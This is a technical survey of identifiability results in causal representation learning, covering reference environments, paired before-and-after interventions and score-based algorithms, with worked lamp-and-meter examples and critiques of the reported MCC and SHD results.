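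A second reference environment would rule out the rotated model. If the arrow is also absent on a day when the lamp's variance is 4, the covariance of w1 and w2 on that day is −1.5, so the rotated model would have to include an arrow between them, which a reference environment doesn't allow. In general, two environments without arrows rule out such rotations if each variable's noise variance changes by a different factor between them.

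Liu and colleagues also say that the data need not include the reference setting, as long as the weights belong to a class of functions that vanish there. This can work if the class is narrow. Suppose a weight is proportional to a drug dose and equals 2 at dose 1 and 4 at dose 2. After the decoder absorbs an amount b, the weights are 2 − b and 4 − b, which are proportional to the dose only if b = 0. But SuaVE represents each environment by a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the all-zero vector corresponds to no environment. A weight of 2 in every environment can then be written as 2(u1 + … + uM), which vanishes at u = 0. With this coding, the condition does not restrict the weights in the observed environments.

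### When some weights never change

A partial version of the theorem covers cases in which only some weights meet the reference condition. The first half is that a variable is recoverable if it has no parents or if all its incoming weights meet the condition. Its proof has the same gap as that of the full theorem. The second half is that a variable is not identifiable if one of its incoming weights is constant or has a fixed part that the decoder can absorb. This half is sound because its proof constructs the rival explicitly.

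According to the theorem, a variable can be recoverable even when its parents are not. Add a buzzer whose loudness is z3 = c(u) z2 + e3, and let the weight from lamp to meter always be 2. The decoder can absorb that arrow and leave w2 = z2 − 2 z1 in place of the reading. In these terms,

z3 = c(u) w2 + 2 c(u) z1 + e3

The buzzer's values are unchanged, but the graph is wrong because the lamp no longer acts on the second variable and now acts directly on the buzzer. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that recovering some of the variables does not guarantee recovering the corresponding part of the graph.

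The false arrow's weight is twice the other weight in every environment. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) exclude such fixed relations by requiring the weights into each variable to vary in every direction. They study linear relations with a linear decoder and need at least as many environments as latent variables, but no reference environment. They also assume that the noises have different distributions, at most one of them Gaussian, which removes the rotation problem.

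Under these conditions the data determine the whole graph, but a variable may stay mixed with any parent that also acts on all of its children. In the chain with the buzzer, the lamp does not act directly on the buzzer, so the meter reading does not stay mixed with the lamp. Without the buzzer, the meter has no children, so the lamp trivially meets the condition and the data cannot distinguish the reading z2 from z2 − b z1. This is the ambiguity shown in the table above, and Jin and Syrgkanis prove that soft interventions cannot in general remove it. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies the practical case of linear latent models with finite samples and fewer environments than latent variables.

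### Simulations, coloured shapes and brain signals

In the main simulations, Liu and colleagues used two latent variables and between 10 and 50 environments with 1,000 samples each. They drew noise means from −2 to 2, noise variances from 0.01 to 3 and weights from 0.1 to 2, and used a random two-layer network as the decoder. SuaVE's MCC was about 0.96 for every number of environments, higher than that of iVAE, a standard VAE, β-VAE (which gives the KL term more weight) and a version of CausalVAE without labels. With three variables and 30 environments, SuaVE's MCC was 0.95 for Gaussian noise and 0.82 or 0.83 for uniform, Laplace or gamma noise.

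These scores are weak support for the theorem. No weight was zero, and Liu and colleagues switched off both reference penalties because changing them had made little difference. They reason that randomly drawn weights are unlikely to contain a constant part, but one can subtract a constant from any list of weights. Since nothing held the weights at zero anywhere, every invertible linear mixture of the true variables fits the data equally well. The networks or the training procedure must therefore have favoured coordinates close to the true ones.

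A method can also reach an MCC of 0.96 with a substantial error in the variables it recovers. With these settings and many environments, a method that returned z1 and z2 − 0.65 z1 would score 0.96, even though the decoder had absorbed more than half of the average weight. A method that returned the two noise terms instead of the variables would score about 0.82.

For the SHD, the only competitor was CausalVAE without labels, which joined every pair of variables. This was easy to beat, because the true graphs had three edges among four variables and four among five, so a fully connected graph has three and six edges too many, respectively. Liu and colleagues also tested a four-variable chain in which one weight was constant or had a constant added to it. SuaVE recovered the variable receiving that arrow poorly, as the partial theorem predicts. But weights between 0.1 and 2 also contain a constant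 part, so these tests differ from the main simulations only in degree.

The image experiment used pictures of a diamond, a triangle and a square in fixed positions. The diamond's colour influenced the triangle's, which influenced the square's. SuaVE's correlations with the three true variables averaged 0.97, against about 0.57 for β-VAE and 0.54 for CausalVAE without labels. Three of the nine correlations published for β-VAE are identical to those for CausalVAE to three decimals, possibly because of a copying error, so the baseline averages may be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues changed SuaVE's first variable, all three colours changed, while changing the last one affected only the square. The preset order already prevents later variables from affecting earlier ones, so this experiment mainly tests whether each coordinate matches one shape.

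The brain data came from functional MRI scans of one person at rest on 84 days, with each day treated as an environment. Liu and colleagues took the signals from six regions in and around the hippocampus as the latent variables, passed them through a random network, and used SuaVE to recover them. They compared the learned edges, ignoring direction, with known anatomical connections. SuaVE had an average SHD of 5.0, and CausalVAE had 9.0. Because CausalVAE joined all 15 pairs, the anatomical reference must contain six edges, so a method that returned no edges would score 6. The connections were not known to vanish on any day, although Liu and colleagues suggest that a partial weakening may be enough.

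### Relations that are not linear

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiable Latent Polynomial Causal Models Through the Lens of Change*, extended the approach to polynomial relations and some non-Gaussian noises, and reduced the required number of environments to 2n + 1. They also considered what is identifiable when part of a mechanism is fixed across environments. If z2 = 3 z1 + λ(u) z1² + e2, the decoder can absorb 3 z1, so z2 is not identifiable. The remainder, λ(u) z1² + e2, may still be identifiable, which they expect but do not prove.

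Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models*, allow any smooth relation of the form

zi = gi( parents of zi; u ) + ei

Their condition requires each variable to have some setting of u at which the derivatives of gi with respect to all the parents are zero. At that setting the variable equals its noise plus a constant, as under a perfect intervention. The setting can differ between variables, other mechanisms may change at the same time, and nobody has to know which variable an environment affects. The theorem again requires 2n + 1 environments and guarantees recovery up to order, scale and shift. If each variable is then distorted invertibly, recovery is up to an elementwise nonlinear map.

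An unchanging part of a mechanism has the same effect as a constant weight. If z2 = a(z1; u) + b(z1) + e2, the decoder can absorb b(z1) and leave z2 − b(z1) as the learned variable. By the partial theorem, z2 is then unidentifiable, but variables that meet the condition can still be recovered.

The proof again treats the noises behind an image as fixed. The polynomial and additive models both include linear Gaussian models, so the rotated lamp and meter example contradicts both theorems. Such counterexamples are harder to construct when the relations are nonlinear, because after a rotation w2 is usually not a function of w1 plus independent noise.

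Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) use this curvature in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. For additive models with Gaussian noise, they place conditions on the third derivatives of the log-density. These derivatives are all zero when the relations are linear, so their theorem excludes the linear case. They can recover the full graph with an unrestricted invertible decoder and no reference environment, though a variable may stay mixed with the same kind of parent as in Jin and Syrgkanis's result. They need more environments, eight instead of five for two joined variables. A reference environment in which the arrow is absent would still help, because there z2 is independent of z1 but a mixture such as z2 − b z1 is not.

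Liu and colleagues used neural networks for the relations between latent variables in their experiments on additive models. Their simulations again had no environment in which an influence vanished, since every coefficient was at least 0.1 in magnitude. On a nonlinear version of the coloured shapes, the correlations averaged 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the polynomial model and 0.81 for iVAE. On the brain data, the MCC was 0.981, compared with 0.977 for the polynomial model and 0.965 for SuaVE's linear model. The SHD was 4.75, still not far below the SHD of 6 for an empty graph.

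Liu and colleagues also applied the method to recorded human movement, treating each combination of person and task, such as smoking or taking a photograph, as an environment. Changing one of the 14 learned variables moved the arm from the shoulder to the wrist, and changing another moved only the wrist. They interpret this, together with the learned graph, as a causal influence of the shoulder on the wrist. That is anatomically plausible, but the true latent variables are unknown, so the learned ones can't be checked against them. It is also doubtful that any of these tasks switches off the shoulder's influence on the wrist. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model's assumptions are untestable in practice.

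## Pairs of observations before and after an intervention

SuaVE compares whole datasets, and no picture in one dataset has a counterpart in another. Pairing a picture of a system before an intervention with a picture of the same system afterwards allows a more direct comparison. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that such pairs can determine the latent variables and the whole graph without labels, a causal ordering, a partial graph or knowledge of which variable the intervention changed. Locatello and colleagues had used similar pairs in 2020 to separate factors with no causal relations between them, a special case of the new theorem.

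To generate a pair, the model draws the noises, computes z and decodes the first picture. It then picks at most one variable at random and gives it a random new value that does not depend on its causes. All other variables keep their noises and equations, so the change still affects the variables downstream in the graph. The same decoder produces the second picture. The pair is called counterfactual because the second picture shows how the same scene would have looked under the intervention.

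### The theorem

The theorem compares two models and makes these assumptions about both:

- The graph has no loops, the noises are independent, and the only independences among the variables are those the graph implies.
- There are n latent variables, and each variable and each noise is a single real number.
- Each mechanism is smooth and invertible in its noise, so a variable's value and its parents' values determine its noise.
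- The decoder is smooth and invertible.
- Every intervention is perfect, random and aimed at no more than one variable.
- Every variable is the target in some of the pairs, and some pairs involve no intervention.

Under these conditions, two models produce the same distribution of pairs exactly when they agree up to the order of the variables and a separate invertible transformation of each variable. Their graphs then match, including the direction of every arrow.

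The lamp and meter illustrate the proof. Write z̃ for the values after the intervention. Changing the lamp leaves the meter's error the same, so z̃2 − 2 z̃1 = z2 − 2 z1. Changing the meter leaves the lamp the same, so z̃1 = z1. A pair with a real change almost never satisfies both equations, so the pairs fall into separate groups, one for each target. Any other model that fits the data must sort the pairs into the same groups, although it may number the groups differently. Ng and colleagues prove that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the order of the variables.

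Perfect interventions then exclude any rival model that replaces the meter reading with a mixed coordinate w2 = z2 + b z1, because w2 still depends on the brightness after somebody sets the meter at random. The same argument applied when the graph was known. The rival with b = −2 is the model whose decoder absorbs the arrow, so the pairs exclude that model without any reference environment.

Nonlinear mixing fails when each latent variable is a real number. A rival model would have to relabel the new meter readings differently for each brightness while keeping their distribution the same. Only two smooth relabellings preserve a smooth distribution on the real line. One leaves every value unchanged, and the other swaps high values for low ones. Neither can change gradually into the other, so the relabelling can't vary with the brightness. This argument doesn't work for angles. If interventions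 spin a dial to a uniformly random position, turning every reading by an amount that depends on the brightness leaves the distribution uniform. Brehmer and colleagues use this idea to construct two models with different graphs and identical pairs. The same problem arises if a latent variable is a vector, because vectors can also be rotated.

The requirement that every variable be a target also matters. If no intervention targets the meter, the model without an arrow fits again, because changing the lamp changes that model's first coordinate and leaves the second, the meter's error, unchanged. Interventions on only the meter would be enough in this example, because they leave the brightness unchanged and reveal the arrow by cutting it.

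Brehmer and colleagues regard perfect interventions as arguably the assumption that real systems violate most. With soft interventions, the mixed coordinate z2 + z1, which was a problem for ICM-VAE, fits the pairs as well as z2 does. Invertible mechanisms are also a stronger assumption here than elsewhere. One can rewrite most structural causal models with invertible mechanisms without changing their predictions for separate pictures, but their predictions for pairs may change.

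### Why the joint search gets stuck

The explicit latent causal model, the most direct implementation, is a VAE with latent variables z and z̃. Its prior is the product of p(z), which factorises along a learned graph, and p(z̃ | z), which follows from the graph, the mechanisms and the intervention target. The target is unknown, so the model sums the probabilities over all possible targets. A penalty on the number of arrows favours sparse graphs.

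Training must find the variables and the graph together, and each is hard to learn without the other. Brehmer and colleagues tried several ways of learning the graph by gradient descent, including the Gumbel-Softmax gates that Graph VAE uses. All of them worked when the model was given the true variables, but none worked reliably when it also had to learn them. Training a separate model for each possible graph and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss was more successful, though the median of three runs was still right for only four of six image datasets. In the other two, DCI disentanglement was 0.45 and 0.43, and the SHD was 3 and 2.

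In many failed runs, the model had connected the right variables but reversed some of the arrows. Suppose a lamp drives a meter, the meter drives a buzzer, and a model has found all three variables but has the chain backwards. The reversed chain belongs to the same Markov equivalence class as the true graph, so it fits p(z) equally well and fits only the pairs badly. The model could correct this by gradually swapping what its lamp and buzzer coordinates represent. Halfway through the swap, however, both coordinates are mixtures of lamp and buzzer, which generally depend on each other even given the meter reading. The chain has no arrow for that dependence, so the loss has to rise before it can fall, and gradient descent stops.

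These failures can be recognised from the loss. On almost every dataset one of the three runs succeeded, and it always had the lowest training and validation loss. In the experiments by Locatello and colleagues on single images, by contrast, no score computed without labels reliably picked out the good runs. With pairs, a wrong model can't match the data distribution, so the loss helps indicate whether the model is right. But trying every graph soon takes too much computation, because the number of possible graphs, ignoring how the variables are numbered, grows from six for three variables to 5,984 for six.

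*Learning Latent Structural Causal Models* (Subramanian, Annadani and colleagues, 2022) avoids the circular search in another way. Its model samples a weighted graph and then computes the latent variables from it, so it doesn't have to infer the variables separately. It doesn't need pairs, but it needs known intervention targets and linear Gaussian relations with equal noise variances. In simulations with five variables and a linear decoder, the model was given the causal order and recovered the graph exactly, and it did nearly as well without the order. With a nonlinear decoder, it could recover the graph when given the order, but its results were not much better than an empty graph when it had to learn the order.

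### Encoding the noise instead

The implicit latent causal model is trained without a graph. Its latent variables are noises, which Brehmer and colleagues call noise encodings. For the first picture, these are the exogenous noises in the usual sense. For the second, they are the noises that would have produced the picture under the original equations, without an intervention. In the lamp and meter example, the encoding of any picture is (z1, z2 − 2 z1).

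| Picture | Variables | Noise encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | (1, 2.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| After setting the lamp to −1 | (−1, −1.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
| After setting the meter to 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |

Setting the lamp changes both variables but only the first noise encoding, while setting the meter changes only the second noise encoding. In any graph, an intervention on one variable changes that variable's noise encoding and no other. The model can therefore infer the target without any information about causes and effects.

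A small formula assigns each coordinate a probability of being the target, which grows with how much that coordinate changes between the two pictures. The encoder then gives each non-target coordinate the same value for both pictures. If the encoder has spread the effect of one intervention over several coordinates, this step discards part of the change and the decoder reconstructs the pictures badly. Training to reduce the reconstruction error therefore moves the encoder towards the true noises.

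The graph can also be recovered from the noise encodings. After somebody sets the meter to a random value r, its encoding is r − 2 e1, which falls by 2 on average when the brightness rises by 1. The prior, however, requires the target's new value to be independent of all the old noises. The model computes each variable's value with a network called a solution function, which takes the variable's noise encoding and may also use the other noises. The meter's solution function must learn to add 2 e1, which recovers r up to scale. When the lamp is the target, its new encoding doesn't depend on e2, so its solution function doesn't need e2. This difference shows that the arrow runs from the lamp to the meter.

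Training still has to coordinate the two tasks, mainly by separating them into stages. The encoder and decoder are first trained as an ordinary VAE. They then learn to reconstruct pairs and infer targets, with a uniform distribution in place of the solution functions. The solution functions are introduced after that. Delaying them made the method substantially more successful, because untrained solution functions would otherwise disturb the encoder. In the last stage, the program infers a causal order and stops each solution function from using later variables. An extra term in the loss rewards the use of all the targets, which keeps the model from leaving some coordinates unused.

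### Extracting the graph after training

Brehmer and colleagues extract the graph in two ways. In the first, they pass the learned variables and the inferred targets to ENCO, a causal discovery program that uses data from interventions.

The second is a heuristic that examines the solution functions directly. It replaces one noise with its median and measures how much each variable changes, which indicates the order of the variables in the graph. In the chain with the buzzer, the buzzer's value depends on all three noises, so the lamp counts as its ancestor. The heuristic then rewrites each solution function in terms of the earlier variables instead of their noises. Once the meter reading is an input, the brightness makes no further difference to the buzzer, so there is no direct arrow from the lamp to the buzzer. Trained networks rarely ignore an input completely, so the user has to choose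 a threshold below which a dependence doesn't count. The heuristic needs no further training, but in the main experiments it found the right graph for seven of the eight datasets, while ENCO found it for all eight.

### Toy data, coloured objects and a robot arm

The toy dataset has 100,000 training pairs and two variables with a curved relationship. An invertible random network maps the variables to two observed numbers.

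For Causal3DIdent, a program renders an object under a coloured spotlight. The latent variables are the object's hue, the spotlight's hue and the spotlight's position. Brehmer and colleagues made six versions, one for each possible three-variable graph, with a different object in each. They chose the graphs freely, so a teapot's hue may depend on the spotlight's position. The theorem doesn't allow angles such as hue, so they restricted each variable to part of the circle.

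CausalCircuit was built to have more natural causal relations. A robot arm moves along an arc above three buttons, each beside a light. Each light's brightness is partly random, but pressing its button makes it brighter on average, and the red light also tends to be brighter when the green or blue one is on. In the true graph, arrows run from the arm to all three lights and from the green and blue lights to the red one.

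The main comparison is with a "disentanglement VAE", which uses the same pairs and infers targets in the same way but assumes the latent variables are independent. The β-VAE ignores the pairing. Each figure below comes from the run with the median validation loss out of three, and the Causal3DIdent figures are averages over the six versions.

| | Toy data | Causal3DIdent | CausalCircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
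| DCI disentanglement, implicit model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| DCI disentanglement, disentanglement VAE | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| DCI disentanglement, β-VAE | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Target accuracy, implicit model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Target accuracy, disentanglement VAE | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SHD, implicit model with ENCO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHD, implicit model with heuristic | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| SHD, disentanglement VAE with ENCO | 1.00 | 1.67 | 5.00 |

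The two paired models infer the targets equally well, as expected, because this step needs only the noises. The disentanglement VAE's graph errors equal the number of arrows in the true graphs (1 for the toy data, 1.67 on average for Causal3DIdent and 5 for CausalCircuit), which is the score an empty graph would get. This VAE had probably found something close to the noises, which have no arrows between them. Here the causal prior clearly contributes something that the extra data alone do not.

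But the images were simple, and the data satisfied most of the theorem's conditions by design. For CausalCircuit, the researchers first compressed each picture to 16 numbers with a separate VAE. The method worked reliably only when the lights had continuous brightness, and it had difficulty separating lights that could only be on or off.

To test larger systems, Brehmer and colleagues generated linear data with 2 to 20 variables, joining each pair with probability one half. The implicit model separated the variables and found the graph with good accuracy up to about 10 variables, but accuracy fell with more. The decoder in this test was only a rotation, so images of ten interacting objects would presumably be harder.

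Later results on less tidy scenes were weaker. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, used the implicit model as a baseline on eight simulated tasks. The implicit model's SHD ranged from 2 for a row of falling dominoes to 17 for images of a spring. It had a lower SHD than their own method on two tasks, but a method can achieve that by predicting few arrows, and the implicit model had the lower precision–recall score on all eight. Their method trains on labels for every variable, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of pairs.

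### When the noise is not shared

Pairs of this kind are hard to collect outside a simulator. Jin and Syrgkanis object that such pairs require direct control over the latent variables, and Komanduri and colleagues note that biologists can measure each cell under only one intervention.

Photographing the same scene twice does not solve the problem if the noise changes in between. Suppose somebody sets the lamp to −1 and the meter's error drifts from 0.5 to −0.3 before the second picture. Both coordinates of the noise encoding change, from (1, 0.5) to (−1, −0.3), so the pair no longer identifies the target with certainty. A small drift may be harmless if the interventions are large. But if every noise variable is redrawn independently, the second picture is independent of the first and the pairing is useless.

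Brehmer and colleagues had in mind a camera filming a person or robot interacting with objects. They concede that the noise is unlikely to stay fixed in real video, and they leave open whether the theorem's conditions approximate real video well enough to be useful.

A simulator can meet the condition exactly. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the full state of a simulator, including its random-number generator, and run it forward from that state twice, once with an action and once with a reference action. They then train a model to predict the difference between the two futures. They also train a control model on the same images from both runs, but without comparing the runs. In one set of experiments on pixels, learning from the difference reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% relative to this control, so the pairing itself helped, beyond the additional data. They aim to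 predict the effects of actions and don't try to recover causal variables or a graph from pixels.

In one synthetic system, four objects formed a ring, and each passed its motion to the next. Each object already had its own coordinates. If one object began to respond one time step later than another, the earlier one was a candidate cause. Training on these delays recovered exactly the four true arrows of the causal graph in each of three runs. This method requires frequent observations, since widely spaced frames reveal which objects an action eventually affects but not the route the effect took.

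### Time series and other relaxations

Time series can remove the need for shared noise. Each state influences the next, and new noise enters at every step. If an intervention affects only a few variables at a time, the others continue to follow their usual mechanisms, which the model can learn from the rest of the sequence. Lippe and colleagues introduced CITRIS in 2022 to learn variables from image sequences in this way, but it must be given the intervention targets and assumes that effects take at least one time step. According to Ding and colleagues' summary of later versions, iCITRIS allows effects within a single step, and BISCUIT learns which variable each binary interaction affects.

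Work on time series has continued. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) deals with effects both within and between time steps. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) turns Causal3DIdent into short sequences in which each state depends on the one before. The test measures how well a nonlinear regression predicts the true factors from the learned representation. A good score doesn't guarantee that each coordinate matches one factor or that the graph is right.

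*Implicit Causal Representation Learning via Switchable Mechanisms* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Gharaee and colleagues, 2024) also uses pairs, but relaxes a different condition by extending the implicit model to soft interventions. It adds a variable that switches between the original mechanism and the altered one. In exchange, the method requires known intervention targets, and it still relies on shared noise.

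Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, represent the intervention itself instead of a complete causal model. They encode the before and after images and train the difference between the codes to involve few variables and not depend on the scene. They tested this on the *Causal Triplet* (2023) benchmark, which is more realistic because only some of the variables have before-and-after pairs. The method did much better than earlier ones on scenes unlike the training data, including real scenes. Recognising an action in a new scene is easier than recovering the graph, and may be possible even when the variables that the action doesn't affect are substantially mixed together.

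Ding and colleagues don't use pairs or try to discover the variables. Labels define what each coordinate means, and the target and value of each intervention are known. In a test with dominoes, 1,800 pictures taken after interventions were enough to recover the whole graph, whereas the same number of additional ordinary pictures left six edges without a direction. Unlabelled variables are harder to identify, but von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that they can also be identifiable without pairs, given two different perfect interventions on each variable.

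## Unpaired data from interventions: comparing density gradients

Unpaired collections of pictures show how an intervention changed the probability of each kind of picture, but not what it did to a particular scene. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of these probabilities to recover causal variables and their graph when the decoder is linear. Their 2024 paper, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, extended the approach to unrestricted invertible decoders.

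### Which gradients an intervention changes

The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, s(z) = ∇ log p(z), and is unrelated to evaluation scores such as the MCC. Each coordinate of the gradient is the rate at which the log density changes as one variable increases and the others stay fixed.

The density factorises into one mechanism per variable, so the log density is a sum:

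log p(z) = log p(z1 | parents of z1) + … + log p(zn | parents of zn)

An intervention on one variable replaces one term of this sum, and that term contains only the variable and its parents. The other terms cancel when we subtract the score after the intervention from the score before it, so the difference can be nonzero only in the coordinates of that variable and its parents. Varici and colleagues prove that a perfect intervention changes all of these coordinates, and that a soft one does too if the noise is additive.

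For the lamp and meter,

log p(z) = −½ z1² − ½ (z2 − 2 z1)² + constant

s(z) = ( −z1 + 2 (z2 − 2 z1), −(z2 − 2 z1) )

Suppose somebody installs a lamp whose brightness has variance 4 instead of 1. The term −z1 becomes −z1/4 and nothing else changes. Now suppose that somebody disconnects the original meter and draws its reading from a Gaussian of variance 1. The new score is (−z1, −z2). Subtracting each new score from the original one gives these differences:

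| Coordinate | More variable lamp | Disconnected meter |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, z1 | −0.75 z1 | 2 (z2 − 2 z1) |
| Meter, z2 | 0 | 2 z1 |

Changing the lamp affects the density gradient only in the lamp's coordinate. Disconnecting the meter affects it in both coordinates, although the lamp works as before, because the replaced mechanism took the lamp's brightness as an input. This reveals the arrow from the lamp to the meter.

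### From latent variables to pictures

Nobody observes z, but score differences carry over to pictures in a simple way. The log density of a picture x = f(z) equals the log density of z minus a term that measures how much the decoder stretches space around z. All environments share the decoder, so this term cancels in a comparison of two environments. The chain rule then gives

score difference in z = J(z)ᵀ × score difference in x

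where J(z) is the decoder's Jacobian at z. Researchers can estimate the differences once, from the pictures, and convert them to the coordinates of any candidate encoder by multiplying by the matching decoder's Jacobian. They then look for an encoder that makes the differences as sparse as they would be for the true variables.

Sparsity alone is not always enough. Converting to the coordinates w1 = z1 and w2 = z2 + b z1, where b is any constant, leaves the lamp's column of the table unchanged and turns the meter's column into 2 (z2 − 2 z1) − 2b z1 and 2 z1. The zeros are in the same places for every b, so these two interventions do not distinguish the meter reading from a mixture of the reading and the brightness.

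A second perfect intervention on the meter rules out any nonzero b. Suppose another collection draws the reading from a Gaussian of variance 4. The score difference between the two meter collections is (0, −0.75 z2). In the mixed coordinates it becomes (0.75 b z2, −0.75 z2), whose first entry is zero only if b = 0.

### The algorithm for a linear decoder

If the decoder is linear, its Jacobian is the same everywhere and one intervention per variable is enough. Varici and colleagues' algorithm for this case, LSCALE-I, needs a collection from the undisturbed system and one for an intervention on each variable. Nobody has to know which variable each intervention targeted. The steps are:

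1. Estimate the score difference between the undisturbed collection and each of the others.
2. Find a causal order, starting from the end. Leave out one environment and look for a direction in the data along which the differences of all the others vanish. Such a direction exists only if the omitted environment's target has no children among the remaining targets. Set that environment aside and repeat.
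3. Find the descendants of each variable. For each later variable, look for a new direction along which the differences vanish in all environments up to that variable's, except those of the earlier variable and its known descendants. If there is none, the later variable is another descendant. The directions found in this way form an estimated decoder, and inverting it gives an encoder.
4. If the interventions are perfect, remove the remaining mixing. A variable that somebody has reset at random must be uncorrelated with every variable before it in the order, so subtract whatever multiples of the earlier variables make this true.
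5. Recompute the score differences in the final coordinates. Draw an arrow into each target from every other coordinate that changes.

In the example, if we leave out the meter's environment, the remaining difference is (−0.75 z1, 0). This is zero along the second coordinate, so the meter comes last. If we leave out the lamp's environment instead, the difference is zero along some direction only if there are constants a1 and a2, not both zero, with a1 (z2 − 2 z1) + a2 z1 = 0 for every picture. No such constants exist, so the lamp has a child. Step 3 returns z1 and z2 + b z1 with b unknown. With the meter disconnected, the covariance of these two coordinates is b, so step 4 subtracts b z1.

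With soft interventions, the algorithm stops after step 3. It also requires that the change in the score's target coordinate not be a multiple of the change in a parent's coordinate. In a linear Gaussian model, this condition fails if the intervention leaves the parent's weight unchanged. For example, suppose the meter becomes noisier, so that e2 has variance 4, but still doubles the brightness. With r = z2 − 2 z1, the score difference is (1.5 r, −0.75 r), which has no component along the direction (1, 2). The algorithm would find no arrow, because the decoder can absorb the doubling in both environments.

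### The algorithm for an unrestricted decoder

The Jacobian of a nonlinear decoder varies from picture to picture, so fixed directions no longer work. The GSCALE-I algorithm handles this case with two different perfect interventions on each variable. The scores of two collections with the same target differ only in that target's coordinate.

For each candidate encoder, the algorithm builds a matrix with one row per learned coordinate and one column per pair of collections that share a target. Each entry is the average absolute score difference. The true encoder gives one nonzero entry per column, and Varici and colleagues prove that no encoder from which the pictures can be reconstructed gives fewer nonzero entries in total. They also prove that any encoder reaching this minimum with a diagonal matrix recovers the variables up to order and a separate invertible transformation of each. The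 algorithm then compares the undisturbed collection with one intervention per variable and identifies each variable's parents as before.

If nobody knows which collections share a target, the algorithm tries every pairing. Only the correct pairing has a solution in which both members of each pair show the same pattern of changes relative to the undisturbed collection and no two variables are parents of each other. Each pairing requires a separate optimisation, and there are 120 pairings for five variables and 3,628,800 for ten.

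The number of nonzero entries has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. In practice, the loss sums the absolute differences between the entries of the matrix and those of the identity matrix, and adds a penalty for poor reconstruction. Using 1 as the target for the diagonal entries doesn't restrict the solution, because rescaling the latent variables can achieve it.

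Varici and colleagues also point out that predicting the result of a new combination of interventions does not require any latent variables. In the lamp example, adding the two columns of the table gives (2 (z2 − 2 z1) − 0.75 z1, 2 z1), which is the score difference for both interventions together. The same addition works directly on the scores of the pictures, and standard sampling methods can then generate pictures from the resulting score. A model can therefore predict combined interventions correctly without having found the causal variables or the graph.

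### How errors in the scores affect the results

In real applications, researchers have to estimate scores from samples. This is easy for a linear Gaussian system, because the score is minus the inverse covariance matrix times x. For other systems, Varici and colleagues used sliced score matching, a general method for fitting a score to data. They also trained a classifier to tell two collections apart. The ideal classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, is the log of the ratio of the two densities, and the gradient of that log ratio is the score difference.

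The simulations had five latent variables and random graphs that contained half of the possible arrows on average. The table gives averages over 100 graphs, with 25 observed dimensions. The exact scores came from the true model, so those columns test the theory and the algorithm without estimation error.

| Decoder | Latent relations | Interventions per variable | MCC, exact scores | SHD, exact scores | MCC, estimated scores | SHD, estimated scores |
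|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | One perfect | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Linear | Linear | One soft | 0.92 | 0.00* | 0.88 | 0.22* |
| Linear | Quadratic | One perfect | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 4.45 |
| Linear | Quadratic | One soft | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 6.43 |
| Nonlinear | Quadratic | Two perfect | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 5.10 |

\* Compares only which variables are ancestors of which.

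The runs with a linear decoder used 50,000 samples per environment, and sliced score matching used 30,000 samples in the nonlinear case. With exact scores, the algorithms' results matched the theorems almost exactly. They still worked well for linear relations when the scores were estimated, but the graphs for quadratic relations were poor. Five variables have ten possible arrows, and the true graphs had five on average, so a method that always returned an empty graph would have an SHD of about 5.

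More data helped much less when the relations were quadratic. With perfect interventions and a linear decoder, increasing the sample size from 5,000 to 50,000 reduced the SHD from 1.58 to 0.08 for linear relations, but only from 6.05 to 4.45 for quadratic ones. The MCC in the quadratic case was at least 0.99 throughout, so the algorithm found the variables but still got the graph wrong.

This is probably because the algorithm has to decide whether a difference is exactly zero to draw the graph. Suppose we estimate the meter's sensitivity as 1.95 from the undisturbed collection and 2 from the collection with the more variable lamp. The meter's coordinate then appears to change by −0.05 z1, and without a suitable threshold the algorithm would draw a false arrow from the meter to the lamp. An error of this size would hardly affect the MCC. When Varici and colleagues added increasing amounts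 of noise to exact scores, the algorithm recovered both the variables and the graph less accurately, and they concluded that it would benefit greatly from a better score estimator.

The nonlinear decoder in the table multiplied z by a matrix and applied tanh to each entry of the result. The encoder had the inverse of tanh built in and only had to learn a matrix, so its task was much easier than learning an unrestricted decoder. A harder test used pictures of three coloured balls, whose six coordinates were the latent variables. Each of five datasets had its own random graph, with two perfect interventions on every coordinate and 10,000 pictures per environment. The MCCs were 0.98, 0.49, 0.65, 0.87 and 0.81. The low values occurred when the networks reconstructed the pictures badly, which a user could notice without knowing the true variables.

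Varici and colleagues compare these results with those of a contrastive method by Buchholz and colleagues, which reached 0.87 with two balls and 0.94 with five. The contrastive method was trained repeatedly on a single dataset, so its results do not show how much they depend on the graph.

### How many interventions, and of what kind

The table below lists the main guarantees for interventions on one variable at a time. None requires knowing which variable each intervention targets, but the interventions must together target every variable. A variable's "surrounding parents" are the parents that also act on all of its children. Varici and colleagues defined this concept in 2023, and Jin and Syrgkanis later adopted it.

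| Decoder | Latent relations | Interventions per variable | Variables | Graph | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any | One perfect | Up to order and scale | Complete | Varici and colleagues |
| Linear | Any | One soft | Mixed with ancestors | Ancestors only | Varici and colleagues |
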